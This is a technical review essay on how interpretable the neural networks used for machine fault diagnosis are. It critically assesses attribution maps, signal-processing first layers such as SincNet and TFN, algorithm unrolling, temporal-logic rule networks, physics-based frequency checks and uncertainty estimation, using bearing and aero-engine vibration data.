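Some fault-diagnosis papers now report numbers for interpretability alongside accuracy, including *CNN-Based Rolling Bearing Fault Diagnosis Method With Quantifiable Interpretability* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). These numbers can measure different things. *An explainable intelligence fault diagnosis framework for rotating machinery* (Yang and Karimi, 2023) uses two metrics from image recognition, Average Drop and Average Increase. Both compare the network's score for the full input with its score for the highlighted part alone. Average Drop is the average percentage fall in the score, so a fall from 0.94 to 0.80 counts as 15 percent. Average Increase is the share of inputs for which the score rises. An explanation that highlights nearly the whole input produces almost no drop, so a low Average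 Drop means little unless the explanation is also selective.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LiteInception*, tested explanations by adding noise to the input. They used flight records from Cessna 172 aircraft, in which 15 sensors measure quantities such as temperature, current and oil pressure once a second. A CNN sorts the records into 19 kinds of maintenance problem with 77 percent accuracy. For each kind, they took the correctly classified record with the highest confidence, added random noise at two strengths and recalculated the maps of four attribution methods. For a leaking intake gasket, the confidence fell from 0.854 to 0.626 and then to 0.339, and all four maps lost their distinct peaks and became diffuse.

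Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps showed the features the network relied on. But the noise covered the whole record, including the parts the maps had marked as unimportant. The test measures whether a map changes when the network becomes less sure. Noise can also make gradients more erratic, which would make a map based on them diffuse even if its original peaks had been in the wrong place. Adding the same noise only to the highlighted stretches, and then only to the others, would have come closer to testing faithfulness.

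They also compared the four methods by listing the five most important sensors according to each. All four lists shared three sensors for an oil cooler problem and none for two of the 19 problems. If each list were five of the 15 sensors chosen at random, all four would have a sensor in common only about one time in six, so the agreement is not chance. But it is not very specific to the problem, since the main battery current was among the shared sensors for nine of the 19.

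The methods' results were less consistent about time. For cylinder compression problems, occlusion located the evidence in the first 9 percent of the flight, while the other three methods located it after the first 22 percent. Wei and colleagues suggest that the early signs could serve as a warning, but because only one of the four methods found them, the first step would be to remove the opening minutes and see whether the diagnosis changes.

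Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks because three of the four use gradients of the same network and can share an error. When two methods disagree, Tang and colleagues recommend first checking that they explain the same class, on the same input and at the same resolution. SHAP and integrated gradients should also use the same reference, such as a healthy machine at the same speed and load. The tester then runs identical removal tests on both maps and repeats them with noise, under other operating conditions and on networks trained from other random starts. The comparison with calculated fault frequencies counts for little until these tests are done. If neither map passes, Tang and colleagues would send the case to an expert rather than let it trigger maintenance automatically.

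## Does building signal processing into the network make it interpretable?

An attribution is a separate calculation about the network and may misrepresent it. Some researchers avoid this calculation by replacing the free weights of the first layer with standard filters that have only a few adjustable settings. The frequency responses of free weights rarely mean anything to an engineer, but after training, anyone can tell from the filters' settings which frequencies the layer passes.

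### From free weights to a formula

The best-known design of this kind, SincNet, comes from speech research. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, calculate all the weights of a kernel from two cut-off frequencies, $f_1$ and $f_2$:

$$g[n]=2f_2\,\mathrm{sinc}(2\pi f_2 n)-2f_1\,\mathrm{sinc}(2\pi f_1 n),\qquad \mathrm{sinc}(x)=\frac{\sin x}{x},$$

where $n$ is the position in the kernel and the frequencies are fractions of the sampling rate. Each term is a filter that passes everything below its cut-off, so the difference passes only the band between the two. With $f_1=2000/48000$ and $f_2=4000/48000$, the kernel is the 2 to 4 kHz filter an analyst might choose for a bearing. Training can move the two cut-offs but cannot turn the kernel into anything other than a band-pass filter. A layer of 80 kernels with 100 weights each has 8,000 free weights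 in an ordinary CNN and 160 in SincNet.

SincNet misidentified the speaker in 0.85 percent of test sentences from 462 speakers, compared with 1.65 percent for an ordinary CNN. With 2,484 speakers, the error rates were closer, at 0.96 and 1.00 percent. The combined frequency response of SincNet's filters peaked at the pitch of the human voice and at two typical vowel resonances, one near 500 Hz and the other between 900 and 1,400 Hz. This is good evidence that the filters were tuned to relevant frequencies, because phoneticians already knew about them.

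Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *WaveletKernelNet*, brought the idea to machine vibration. Their kernels are wavelets, short oscillations that swell and die away. One version uses the Morlet wavelet,

$$\psi(t)=\frac{C}{\sqrt{s}}\,e^{-(t-u)^2/2s^2}\cos\!\Big(\frac{5(t-u)}{s}\Big),$$

where $C$ is a constant, $u$ shifts the wavelet in time and $s$ stretches it. An $s$ of 0.27 milliseconds gives an oscillation at about 3,000 Hz. Another version uses the Laplace wavelet, which starts abruptly and then dies away, much like the ringing after a blow in a damaged bearing. They compared these with an ordinary CNN and with kernels based on a sine function. The tests included bevel gears in an aero-engine, with sensors on the accessory casing.

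| Test | Ordinary CNN | Sine kernels | Morlet kernels | Laplace kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing, seven classes | 89.59% | 86.72% | 92.85% | 99.91% |
| Helical gear, seven classes | 83.45% | 77.21% | 95.15% | 97.59% |
| Aero-engine bevel gear, 500 rpm | 80.58% | 86.41% | 87.48% | 98.85% |
| Aero-engine bevel gear, 2,000 rpm | 94.58% | 88.92% | 97.98% | 98.65% |
| Aero-engine bevel gear, 3,900 rpm | 91.97% | 81.49% | 94.89% | 99.42% |

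A formula evidently helps if it suits the signal. The sine kernels did worse than free weights in four of the five tests, and training could not correct the choice of formula because it could only adjust the formula's settings. The bearing result is weak evidence about new machines, because Li, Zhao and colleagues divided windows from the same data at random between training and testing. They had cut two minutes of vibration per fault into windows of about 10 milliseconds, a fifth of a turn of the shaft.

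The wavelets also remove only a small share of the network's parameters. They reduce the first layer from 1,700 parameters to 200, but the later layers still have 45,101, which is 96 percent of the ordinary network's total.

### The layer in the Time-Frequency Network

The Time-Frequency Network (TFN) of Chen and colleagues adds a layer in front of an ordinary CNN instead of replacing the CNN's own first layer. SincNet and WaveletKernelNet output a filtered signal, which still oscillates. A strong 3,000 Hz vibration therefore gives an output of zero 6,000 times a second, whenever the wave crosses zero. TFN avoids this with pairs of kernels. In its simplest version, which imitates the short-time Fourier transform, both kernels of a pair follow from one complex function,

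$$\psi_f[n]=\exp\!\Big(-\frac12\Big(\frac{n}{0.52\,N_c}\Big)^2\Big)\,e^{2\pi i f n},\qquad n=-(N_c-1),\dots,N_c-1,$$

where $N_c$ is the number of channels in the layer. The real part is a cosine under a bell-shaped window, and the imaginary part is the matching sine. The layer convolves the signal with each, which gives $h_{real}$ and $h_{imag}$, and combines them into the modulus

$$h=\sqrt{h_{real}^2+h_{imag}^2}.$$

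The result is the strength of the vibration around frequency $f$ at each moment, regardless of its phase. Each channel has one trainable parameter, the centre frequency $f$, which must lie between zero and half the sampling rate. A layer with 64 channels therefore has 64 trainable parameters, whereas an ordinary layer with kernels of the same length would have 8,128.

This layer comes close to the first two steps of envelope analysis. At 48,000 readings a second, for an outer-race fault with ringing at 3,000 Hz, a channel tuned to that frequency in the 64-channel version outputs a curve that follows the ringing's 107 Hz rise and fall and keeps about nine tenths of it. An analyst would then calculate the curve's spectrum, whereas TFN passes the curve to the backbone CNN, where nobody has specified what happens to it.

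Two other versions of the layer use chirplets and Morlet wavelets. The chirplet version adds a second trainable number, which makes the frequency change steadily along the kernel. In a 64-channel layer at 48,000 readings a second, the frequency can change by up to about 9,500 Hz within 2.6 milliseconds. No shaft accelerates that fast, so this number mostly controls how wide a band the filter passes. The Morlet version has one trainable number, which stretches or shrinks the wavelet and so changes its centre frequency and bandwidth together.

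### Does accuracy suffer?

In Chen and colleagues' own tests, TFN's prescribed structure improved accuracy, although according to Chen's thesis such a structure can reduce it. They used CWRU recordings made at 48,000 readings a second, because nearly every model was close to perfect on those made at a lower rate. They cut 450 windows per class, each 1,024 readings long, trained on 60 percent of them and repeated each run ten times. With 64 or 128 channels, all three versions of TFN were close to 100 percent accurate, ahead of the backbone alone, SincNet and WaveletKernelNet.

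They put the layer in front of three standard CNNs of increasing depth to see whether the gain depended on the backbone. This test used recordings at full motor load and 128 channels.

| Backbone | Alone | With Fourier layer | With chirplet layer | With Morlet layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 90.02% | 95.71% | 94.25% | 98.96% |
| AlexNet | 97.32% | 98.27% | 97.84% | 99.89% |
| ResNet | 97.74% | 99.58% | 98.79% | 99.96% |

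The layer helps most when data are scarce. With five training windows per class, the TFNs reached about 75 percent and the other models stayed below 65 percent. With 50 windows per class, the TFNs were close to 100 percent, about five points ahead, and with 300 they led by one or two points. The layer probably helps more with little data because it begins as a set of band-pass filters and does not have to learn filtering from the examples.

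The planetary gearbox test had five classes, from a healthy gearbox to combined damage to a gear and a bearing. Chen and colleagues used 264 training and 176 test windows per class and added noise as strong as the signal. The backbone alone was 97.8 percent accurate, so TFN could improve on it only slightly, and TFN needed at least 32 channels to reach its best accuracy. On a bearing from an aerospace flywheel, with the same amount of added noise, the backbone reached 87.3 percent and the best TFN 98.3 percent. But an extra first layer with ordinary random weights raised the backbone to about 93 percent, so roughly half of the gain came from adding a layer of any kind.

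These comparisons have the weakness described earlier for random splits. The 450 windows per class together last 9.6 seconds, which is nearly a whole CWRU recording. The experiments show that TFN learns to separate such recordings faster and from fewer examples, but they do not test it on new bearings.

The rankings also change from paper to paper. Laplace wavelets were far ahead of Morlet wavelets in Li, Zhao and colleagues' tests, but in TFN's comparison of training speed, WaveletKernelNet did slightly better with Morlet wavelets. Sine kernels came last in one paper, while SincNet was among the better competing methods in the other. An engineer therefore cannot rely on a published table to choose the best formula for a new machine.

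These designs take longer to train. In the TFN study, the backbone alone trained in about 22 seconds. Adding a 128-channel layer calculated from a formula raised that to nearly 350 seconds for SincNet and WaveletKernelNet and nearly 400 for TFN. The extra time hardly matters for a single network, but it becomes significant when a study repeats training on many splits and random starts.

### What the frequency response of the layer shows

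Chen and colleagues argue that TFN reveals the basis of its decisions because the backbone can use only the frequencies that pass through the first layer. They calculate each channel's frequency response, average the responses, and take the peaks as the frequencies the network focuses on.

For the CWRU data, they compared these peaks with the same four high-energy bands as for ordinary kernels. Both the Fourier and chirplet versions had a peak in each band, but the Fourier version also had two peaks outside the bands, while the chirplet version had none. The pattern was much the same on the gearbox and flywheel data, where they marked five bands. They concluded that the chirplet version was the most interpretable.

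The argument holds in only one direction. A frequency that no filter passes cannot affect the diagnosis, but the backbone may ignore a frequency that does pass. Ravanelli and Bengio note that SincNet doesn't learn how strongly each filter should count, because later layers can easily set that weighting. TFN's centre frequencies don't set it either. A channel still contributes fully to the averaged response even if the backbone multiplies it by weights close to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the clean chirplet result arises because a channel widens its band when it extracts nothing useful. If so, the average includes channels that contribute little to the diagnosis.

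Matching the energy of the recordings is also the wrong standard. Chen and colleagues call the four bands "information frequency bands", but they identified them by amplitude. A gear that vibrates equally strongly in healthy and damaged machines adds a lot of energy to the spectrum but doesn't help detect the damage. A better check would be to add the same strong tone to every recording. If the filters moved towards the tone, a peak in the response would indicate energy rather than diagnostic value.

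The Morlet version fits the claim least well. Its averaged response changed little in training and had only one barely visible peak, so Chen and colleagues rank it last for interpretability. Yet it was the most accurate version with all three standard backbones, and it learned fastest. Either the match between response and energy has little to do with how the network diagnoses faults, or the Morlet layer works well as a nearly fixed set of filters and the learning happens in the layers after it.

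Audio research points to the second possibility. In *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) trained filters with almost the same formula as TFN's Fourier version, starting from four different arrangements. In a speech detection task, evenly spaced filters moved by 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and randomly placed ones by 0.23. After training, the randomly placed filters still performed worse, scoring 0.807 against 0.862 for the evenly spaced ones, where 1 is perfect. Filters moved more in a task with 397 bird species, but the overall arrangement usually stayed recognisable. Training the filters did improve nearly all the results. Still, an engineer who reads a frequency response from such a layer may largely be reading the designer's starting values.

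The inspected networks also differ from the accurate ones. To get a clear picture, Chen and colleagues used only eight channels and the easier recordings, which have 12,000 readings a second. Because kernel length depends on the number of channels, each filter has 15 weights and passes a band about 1,200 Hz wide, a fifth of the spectrum. Matching four broad bands is not very demanding for filters this wide.

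### The layers behind the first

*Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with Temporal Logic Neural Network* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) argues that most visual interpretations rely on the features of a single layer and so cannot explain how the network reaches its decision. This objection applies especially to TFN. Its new layer has 64 readable parameters, but it passes 64 channels instead of one signal to the backbone's first layer, which grows from 240 weights to 15,360. TFN therefore has more unreadable parameters than the backbone alone, about 3,000 for every readable one.

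Even with the new layer in front, a value in the backbone's last convolutional layer still depends on only about 3 milliseconds of vibration, a third of the time between two outer-race blows. The dense layers can therefore most easily use the strength of each band in each quarter of the window, which depends on the housing as well as the fault. From a centre frequency of 3,000 Hz, an engineer can tell which band is available to the network, but not how the network identifies the damaged ring.

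An engineer dealing with one alarm learns even less from the frequency response, because it is the same for every window. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that in physically constrained networks in general, kernel centre frequencies and similar quantities guide the training, but the user usually receives only a label and a score with each diagnosis.

Later designs have improved the first layer more than they have made the other layers interpretable. *CTNet* (2025) uses chirplet kernels with four trainable parameters: bandwidth, position in time, frequency and rate of frequency change. Separating bandwidth from the rate of change makes the parameters easier to interpret than TFN's. According to *CTNet*, the network was more accurate than the networks it was compared with on a public dataset, a laboratory dataset and one from an engineering application, and it focused on frequency bands with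 prominent fault characteristics. In a paper submitted in December 2025, Liu and Zhang also replace only the first layer, using complex Morlet wavelets, but add trainable weights for the frequency bands. These weights show how strongly the layer passes on each band, although later layers can still amplify or cancel it.

In *Optimized S-transform embedded time–frequency interpretable neural network for aero-engine fault diagnosis*, Ying, Wei and colleagues (2026) design a network for aero-engine signals, which are very noisy and come from engines running at changing speeds. They build the first layer from the S-transform, a time-frequency method whose window shrinks as frequency rises. In the standard version, the window's standard deviation is one divided by the frequency, which is 10 milliseconds at 100 Hz and a third of a millisecond at 3,000 Hz. This gives slow vibration fine frequency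 resolution and keeps bursts of ringing separate in time. Ying and colleagues add two learned parameters that control how the window changes with frequency. On three aero-engine datasets with bearing and rotor faults, the network outperformed eight other methods, including under noise and with few examples. Ying and colleagues support the claim of interpretability with pictures of the learned features and the overall frequency response, so the objections to TFN's response apply here too.

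A few networks repeat the constraint at several depths. *AHWCN* (2025) stacks wavelet layers in a hierarchy and uses an attention module to give more weight to some parts of the time-frequency picture. It reached 98.33 and 98.24 percent accuracy on two datasets, and its maps located the characteristic fault frequencies. A removal test would be needed to show whether the maps are faithful, meaning that the network's decision depended on those frequencies.

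### Making every layer a step of a known calculation

Algorithm unrolling gives all the main layers a purpose from the start. It begins with sparse coding, which tries to rebuild a signal $x$ from as few building blocks as possible. For a bearing, a building block could be one burst of ringing that starts at a particular moment. Let the columns of a matrix $D$ be these blocks and let $z$ list how much of each the signal contains. The task is to find the $z$ that minimises

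$$\tfrac12\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values in $z$ and so penalises the use of many blocks, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. A standard method, iterative soft thresholding, starts from a guess and improves it in steps:

$$z_{k+1}=S_{\lambda/L}\!\Big(z_k+\tfrac1L D^{\top}(x-Dz_k)\Big).$$

Each step calculates the remainder $x-Dz_k$, the part of the signal that the current guess $z_k$ does not reproduce, and measures how closely each block matches it. It adds $1/L$ times the result to $z_k$, then applies the threshold $S$, which moves every value towards zero by $\lambda/L$, or to zero if it is closer than that. With a threshold of 0.1, a value of 0.80 becomes 0.70 and a value of 0.05, probably noise, becomes 0.

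Such a step consists of weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear operation, like a layer of a neural network, so ten steps make a ten-layer network. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) explains that developers train the parameters of each step on data instead of setting them by hand, which can make the network better than the original algorithm. If the blocks are bursts, the result is easy to read. For example, non-zero entries in $z$ every 9.3 milliseconds mean 107 blows a second.

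*Interpretable Neural Network via Algorithm Unrolling for Mechanical Fault Diagnosis* (2022) applies this to bearings and gears with a network called NISTA-Net. In simulations and two experiments, it extracted the fault features well and outperformed the networks it was compared with. The paper also proposes a way to visualise the learned features and check whether they are meaningful. This check is needed because training can change $D$, the thresholds and the step sizes. The trained layers may therefore no longer solve the sparse-coding problem they were designed to solve, and a learned block need not look like a burst.

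*Adversarial Algorithm Unrolling Network for Interpretable Mechanical Anomaly Detection* (2023) uses the same approach to detect abnormal vibration, unrolling sparse coding into an encoder and a decoder. *Interpretable Network Construction for Intelligent Monitoring and Diagnosis* (2024), a paper in Chinese from Xi'an Jiaotong University and Aero Engine Corporation of China, adapts the method to aero-engines. It builds prior knowledge of engine vibration into the sparse-coding model and unrolls the solver into a core network. One sub-network detects anomalies and another extracts features for diagnosis. The researchers applied it to long-term test data from a real aero-engine and describe its diagnosis of the inter-shaft bearing as effective and credible.

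This test is stronger evidence of practical use than any test-rig result, because the vibration had to travel through a real engine to reach the sensor. But one engine provides very few independent faults, so the test cannot measure how often the network would miss a damaged bearing.

Noise has received more attention than transfer between machines. *Model-driven deep unrolling* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents an unrolled network designed to resist noise attacks, motivated largely by aero-engines. *A novel interpretable physics-informed adaptive algorithm unrolling network* (Xiao, 2026) reports fewer parameters and robust results under noise and changed working conditions. However, *Interpretable triple feature extractor transfer network for intelligent fault diagnosis* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes existing interpretable networks as unable to diagnose across domains,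 such as from one working condition to another, and presents an unrolled network built to do so. This suggests that an interpretable structure does not by itself make a network generalize.

### Networks whose output is a rule

Chen, Lu and colleagues go furthest in making the decision itself interpretable. Their network can be translated into a formula in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this value always stays below 0.3 in this interval". One layer compares the input with learned thresholds. The next applies the operators "always" and "eventually" over learned intervals, and the last two layers join the resulting statements with "and" and "or". Training adds statements while the error is too high and removes those with small weights. The network outputs a margin whose sign shows whether the recording satisfies the formula.

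For inner-race damage, the network learned

$$\Diamond_{[0,5]}\Box_{[58,66]}(x\ge 0.05)\ \wedge\ \Box_{[14,31]}(x<0.3)\ \wedge\ \Box_{[45,52]}(x<0.04).$$

The symbol $\Box$ means "always", $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\wedge$ means "and". The values at positions 58 to 66, or at the same positions moved along by up to five places, must all be at least 0.05. All values at positions 14 to 31 must be below 0.3, and all those at positions 45 to 52 must be below 0.04. Anyone can apply this rule by hand and see which condition failed. On test data, the rules for inner-race damage and healthy bearings made no errors, and those for outer-race and rolling-element damage were wrong 4.5 percent of the time. Each damage type came from only one bearing, so these figures don't show whether the rules work on other bearings.

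The rule is readable, but the positions it refers to are not times or frequencies in hertz. Chen, Lu and colleagues split each window of 1,024 readings into frequency bands, calculated a measure of energy for each, joined the results and shortened them to 128 values. An engineer would have to trace positions 58 to 66 back through these steps before comparing them with anything in the bearing. The rule contains no shaft speed or fault frequency, so it cannot explain why the damage should be in the inner race rather than the outer one. Chen, Lu and colleagues nevertheless take it as confirming the fault mechanism and infer that more lubrication would reduce the risk of failure, although lubrication does not repair a pit.

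They also trained a separate rule for each condition. A recording might satisfy two rules or none, and satisfying none is a useful warning that softmax scores cannot give. *Multi-class Temporal Logic Neural Networks* (Li and Tron, 2024) later extended such networks to handle several classes at once, for time-series data in general. The review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) lists rules and logical predicates, alongside physical parameters, as examples of model structure with a clear meaning. A rule is clear to a maintenance engineer only if its inputs are. If the inputs were the envelope's strength at each characteristic fault frequency, the engineer could dispute any step from signal to diagnosis, as with an analyst's report.

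## Can performance tests or physical checks take the place of an explanation?

Some people think only an interpretable model is acceptable when a wrong decision can kill. Others would accept an opaque network if enough tests show that it works. A third option is to keep the network opaque and compare each diagnosis with something independent of the network, such as the calculated fault frequency.

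### Interpretable models only

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the strictest view, arguing in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the network on every input could replace it. One that matches it 90 percent of the time is wrong one time in ten, and the user cannot tell when. Rudin also objects that a heat map shows which parts of the input a network uses but not how it uses them. In one example, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost the same. Similarly, a vibration heat map that peaks at 3,000 Hz for both inner-race and outer-race damage would not show how the network tells them apart.

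According to Rudin, people accept opaque models because they believe these models are more accurate, which is a myth for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent in performance, and the significant gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

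Bearings do have meaningful features. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) described each CWRU window by three numbers, the strength of its envelope spectrum at the fault frequencies of the outer race, the inner race and the ball. A classifier using only these numbers got 232 of 233 test windows right. When the numbers came from the ordinary spectrum instead, accuracy was 68 percent. The test windows came from a motor load not used in training but from the same bearings, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on others. On new bearings, though, Vieira and colleagues' random forest, which also used envelope features, outperformed their CNN.

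Simple models are not always more reliable under new operating conditions. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues trained models on Jiangnan University recordings made at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute and tested them on recordings made at 1,000. Logistic regression scored 58 percent, and two kinds of tree ensemble scored 30 and 41 percent. But when they held out the no-load recordings of the CWRU data, the tree ensembles scored 99 to 100 percent and logistic regression scored 69 percent.

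Damage without the classic symptoms is a harder problem for Rudin's position. Engineers can only define features for faults whose effect on the vibration they understand, and the networks of Decker and colleagues also found some faults that envelope analysis misses. Rudin's rule can accommodate this, because it excludes a black box only where an interpretable model does equally well. The manufacturer would have to show that the network finds faults that the envelope indicators miss.

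*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, but argues that they can still improve users' understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. For maintenance, the heat maps that helped factory workers find defects are evidence for this view, although an engineer cannot check a heat map over a vibration signal by eye.

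### Tested performance, as in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues that proven accuracy matters more than explanation. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this position reliabilism and also associates it with Durán and Jongsma. It describes the rationale as consistency, meaning that machine-learning models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium affects mood. Accepted explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory of the disease that clinical trials eventually refuted.

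London argues that a system should do only the tasks it has been tested on, and that the tests should use several datasets that reflect the variety of real use. London also wants developers to look for the conditions under which the system fails, compare it with existing practice in prospective trials and keep auditing it afterwards.

However, this argument assumes that causes are poorly understood. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where the theory is complete enough for an engineer to justify a bridge design from it. Diagnosing a pitted bearing is much more like designing a bridge. The bearing's geometry and speed determine how often the impacts occur, so an engineer can judge the diagnosis against a standard that doctors lacked for aspirin. Medicine is the better comparison for damage that produces no regular impacts, or for vibration that reaches a sensor through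 two shafts and a casing.

Reliabilism also requires enough cases to test on. A drug trial can recruit patients who have the disease, but nobody can collect the roughly 3,000 independent faults needed to show a miss rate below one in a thousand. A company with thousands of similar pumps is in a better position because its bearings fail regularly, mechanics see the damage when they replace them, and a missed fault causes financial loss rather than deaths. London's programme could work there without any explanation.

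A test score may also not hold when the shaft speed changes. With a random split, an earlier version of the pipeline of Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues scored 82.6 percent on the Jiangnan data. Their combined model scored 40.6 percent at 1,000 revolutions per minute when that speed was left out of training, and 24.7 and 27.1 percent when 600 and 800 were left out instead. Answering "healthy" every time would have scored 50 percent. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues suspect that the low scores are partly due to the signal windows, each of which covers only a fifth to a third of a shaft turn.

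A test rather than an explanation revealed this failure, which supports London's view. But testing covers only the speeds that were tried. An aero-engine's two shaft speeds vary continuously, and the formula for the fault frequency applies to every combination of them. This is the best reason to use the physics, either inside the model or as a check on it.

### The Diagnostic Evidence Network

In July 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues presented the Diagnostic Evidence Network (DENet), whose output an engineer can compare with a calculated value. A shared encoder turns a window of 1,024 readings into features, which three small output parts, called heads, then use. One head predicts the class, another gives a frequency in hertz, and the third gives each reading a probability of belonging to an impact.

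The usual encoder is a state space model, which processes the signal in order and keeps a running summary, but other types also work. With a one-dimensional CNN, accuracy on the Paderborn data was 97.35 percent without the two extra heads and 97.21 percent with them. Chen, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy over four encoders and 20 pairs of runs.

For one outer-race recording, DENet reported the right class with a confidence of 1.0 and a frequency of 74.63 Hz, which is 1.69 Hz below the calculated outer-race frequency of 76.32 Hz. Its average frequency error over all faults was 6.17 Hz on the Paderborn data and 6.10 Hz on the Jiangnan data. On the Paderborn data, the average error was 1.26 Hz for outer-race damage and 12.35 Hz for inner-race damage. These two fault frequencies are 47 Hz apart, so the reported frequencies are accurate enough to distinguish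 them in most windows.

The gap between the two frequencies can serve as a warning. Let $\hat f$ be the frequency that DENet gives, $\hat y$ the class it has chosen and $f(\hat y)$ the calculated frequency for that class:

$$|\Delta f|=|\hat f-f(\hat y)|.$$

Calculating this requires only the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed, not the true fault. Chen, Liu and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the gap identifies wrong diagnoses. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis has a larger gap than a randomly chosen correct one.

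| Warning signal | AUROC, Paderborn | AUROC, Jiangnan |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency gap | 0.970 | 0.871 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| Both combined | 0.984 | 0.971 |

Ordinary softmax confidence was therefore the better detector on both datasets, and adding the frequency gap to it hardly changed the result. To catch 95 percent of the wrong diagnoses, an operator using the frequency gap would also have to question 12.1 percent of the correct ones on the Paderborn data and 42.6 percent on the Jiangnan data, compared with 6.1 and 14.9 percent using softmax confidence. The Jiangnan figures are based on only 15 wrong diagnoses.

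The gap does sort the Paderborn diagnoses by risk, as their error rates show.

| Frequency gap | Fault diagnoses | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 Hz | 14,315 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 5 to 10 Hz | 1,720 | 9 | 0.52% |
| 10 to 20 Hz | 658 | 11 | 1.67% |
| Over 20 Hz | 1,339 | 205 | 15.31% |

An expert who reviewed every diagnosis with a gap above 10 Hz would check 11 percent of the fault diagnoses and find 216 of the 230 errors. Seven of these were errors that an operator would have missed by accepting every diagnosis with a confidence above 0.99, although seven cases are few. Among these high-confidence diagnoses, 7 of 905 were wrong when the gap exceeded 10 Hz, compared with 7 of 15,960 when it did not.

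### How independent is the frequency?

The check would be strong if DENet measured the rate of the blows, but the evidence suggests that it mostly does not. During training, the target for the frequency head was the calculated frequency of the labelled fault, or the shaft frequency for healthy bearings. Every Paderborn recording in the experiment had the same speed, so there were only three targets, 25, 76.32 and 123.68 Hz, one for each class. A network could therefore identify the class and output its target frequency without measuring the rate. If it classified every recording correctly, its error would be zero, so an average error of 6 Hz is not evidence that DENet measures the rate.

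Chen, Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by stretching or compressing half of the training windows in time, by a factor between 0.8 and 1.25, and scaling the target to match, so that one class has many targets. But compressing a recording raises all its frequencies by the same factor. If the blows come 25 percent faster, ringing at 3,000 Hz also moves to 3,750 Hz. The network can recognise the class, estimate the compression from the ringing, and give the right answer without measuring the time between blows.

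In most Paderborn windows, the frequency head could not have measured the time between outer-race blows. Each window lasts 16 milliseconds and the blows are 13.1 milliseconds apart, so about four windows in five contain only one blow. Yet the average error for outer-race damage was just 1.26 Hz. Chen, Liu and colleagues presume that the frequency head relies on other properties of the signal, such as how quickly the ringing dies away.

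The Jiangnan results are slightly more favorable to DENet, whose error was 6.10 Hz. The best constant guess for each class would be wrong by 9.37 Hz on average because the three speeds shift the fault frequencies, so DENet must use some information about speed. But all three speeds occurred in training, so the result does not show that the head would be accurate at a fourth speed.

The frequency head is probably best understood as a second classifier whose output is in hertz. It cannot merely copy the chosen class, or the gap between its output and the frequency expected for that class would always be close to zero and would detect nothing. Of the 230 wrong fault diagnoses on the Paderborn data, 193 were healthy windows that DENet classified as inner-race damage. If the frequency head classifies such a window as healthy, it outputs about 25 Hz instead of 124 Hz, and the gap is large. This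 check has some value, but both heads share an encoder, so any shortcut in the shared features can cause errors in both at once.

This happened with the missed faults. DENet classified 182 damaged windows as healthy, 178 of them with inner-race damage. It also assigned most of the misclassified inner-race windows a frequency near the shaft speed, so its two heads agreed on the wrong answer. The published check does not cover diagnoses of "healthy", so it could not catch these 182 of the 412 errors on the Paderborn test data, which are the most serious kind. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that catching them requires evidence that does not depend on the same encoder.

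The test data also came from the training bearings, because half-overlapping windows were split at random into training, validation and test sets. On a new bearing, both heads would work from unfamiliar features, and the gap might be much less informative. The impact head adds little independent evidence, because its training labels came from a simple procedure that an engineer could run directly on the signal. The procedure marks peaks in the smoothed envelope above 1.5 times the envelope's average, and it also marks impacts in healthy bearings.

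### Letting the network decline to answer

A network could also report its confidence in each diagnosis and pass the doubtful cases to a person. Its confidence must then be calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the diagnoses with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* notes that modern deep networks are often miscalibrated and that temperature scaling is a simple remedy. Temperature scaling divides the class numbers by a constant before the softmax step. In the first section's example, dividing the numbers 4, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the top score from 0.94 to 0.74 without changing the diagnosis. Developers fit the constant on recordings with known faults, so it is right only for similar recordings.

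Another approach asks several networks. Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, averaged the scores of four separately trained networks, an arrangement called a deep ensemble, and calculated the entropy of the averages $p_c$:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c.$$

If two networks assign probability 1 to outer-race damage and the other two assign probability 1 to inner-race damage, the average is 0.5 for each fault and $H$ is 0.69, even though no individual network is uncertain. If all four assign probability 1 to the same fault, $H$ is zero.

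They used six classes of CWRU recordings, left one class out of training at a time, and counted how often each method flagged the unknown class as untrustworthy and how often it flagged known classes by mistake.

| Method | Unknown class flagged | Known classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random dropout during testing | 71.4% | 9.0% |
| Bayesian network (weights drawn at random from learned distributions) | 70.4% | 14.9% |
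| Four identical networks | 93.9% | 14.6% |
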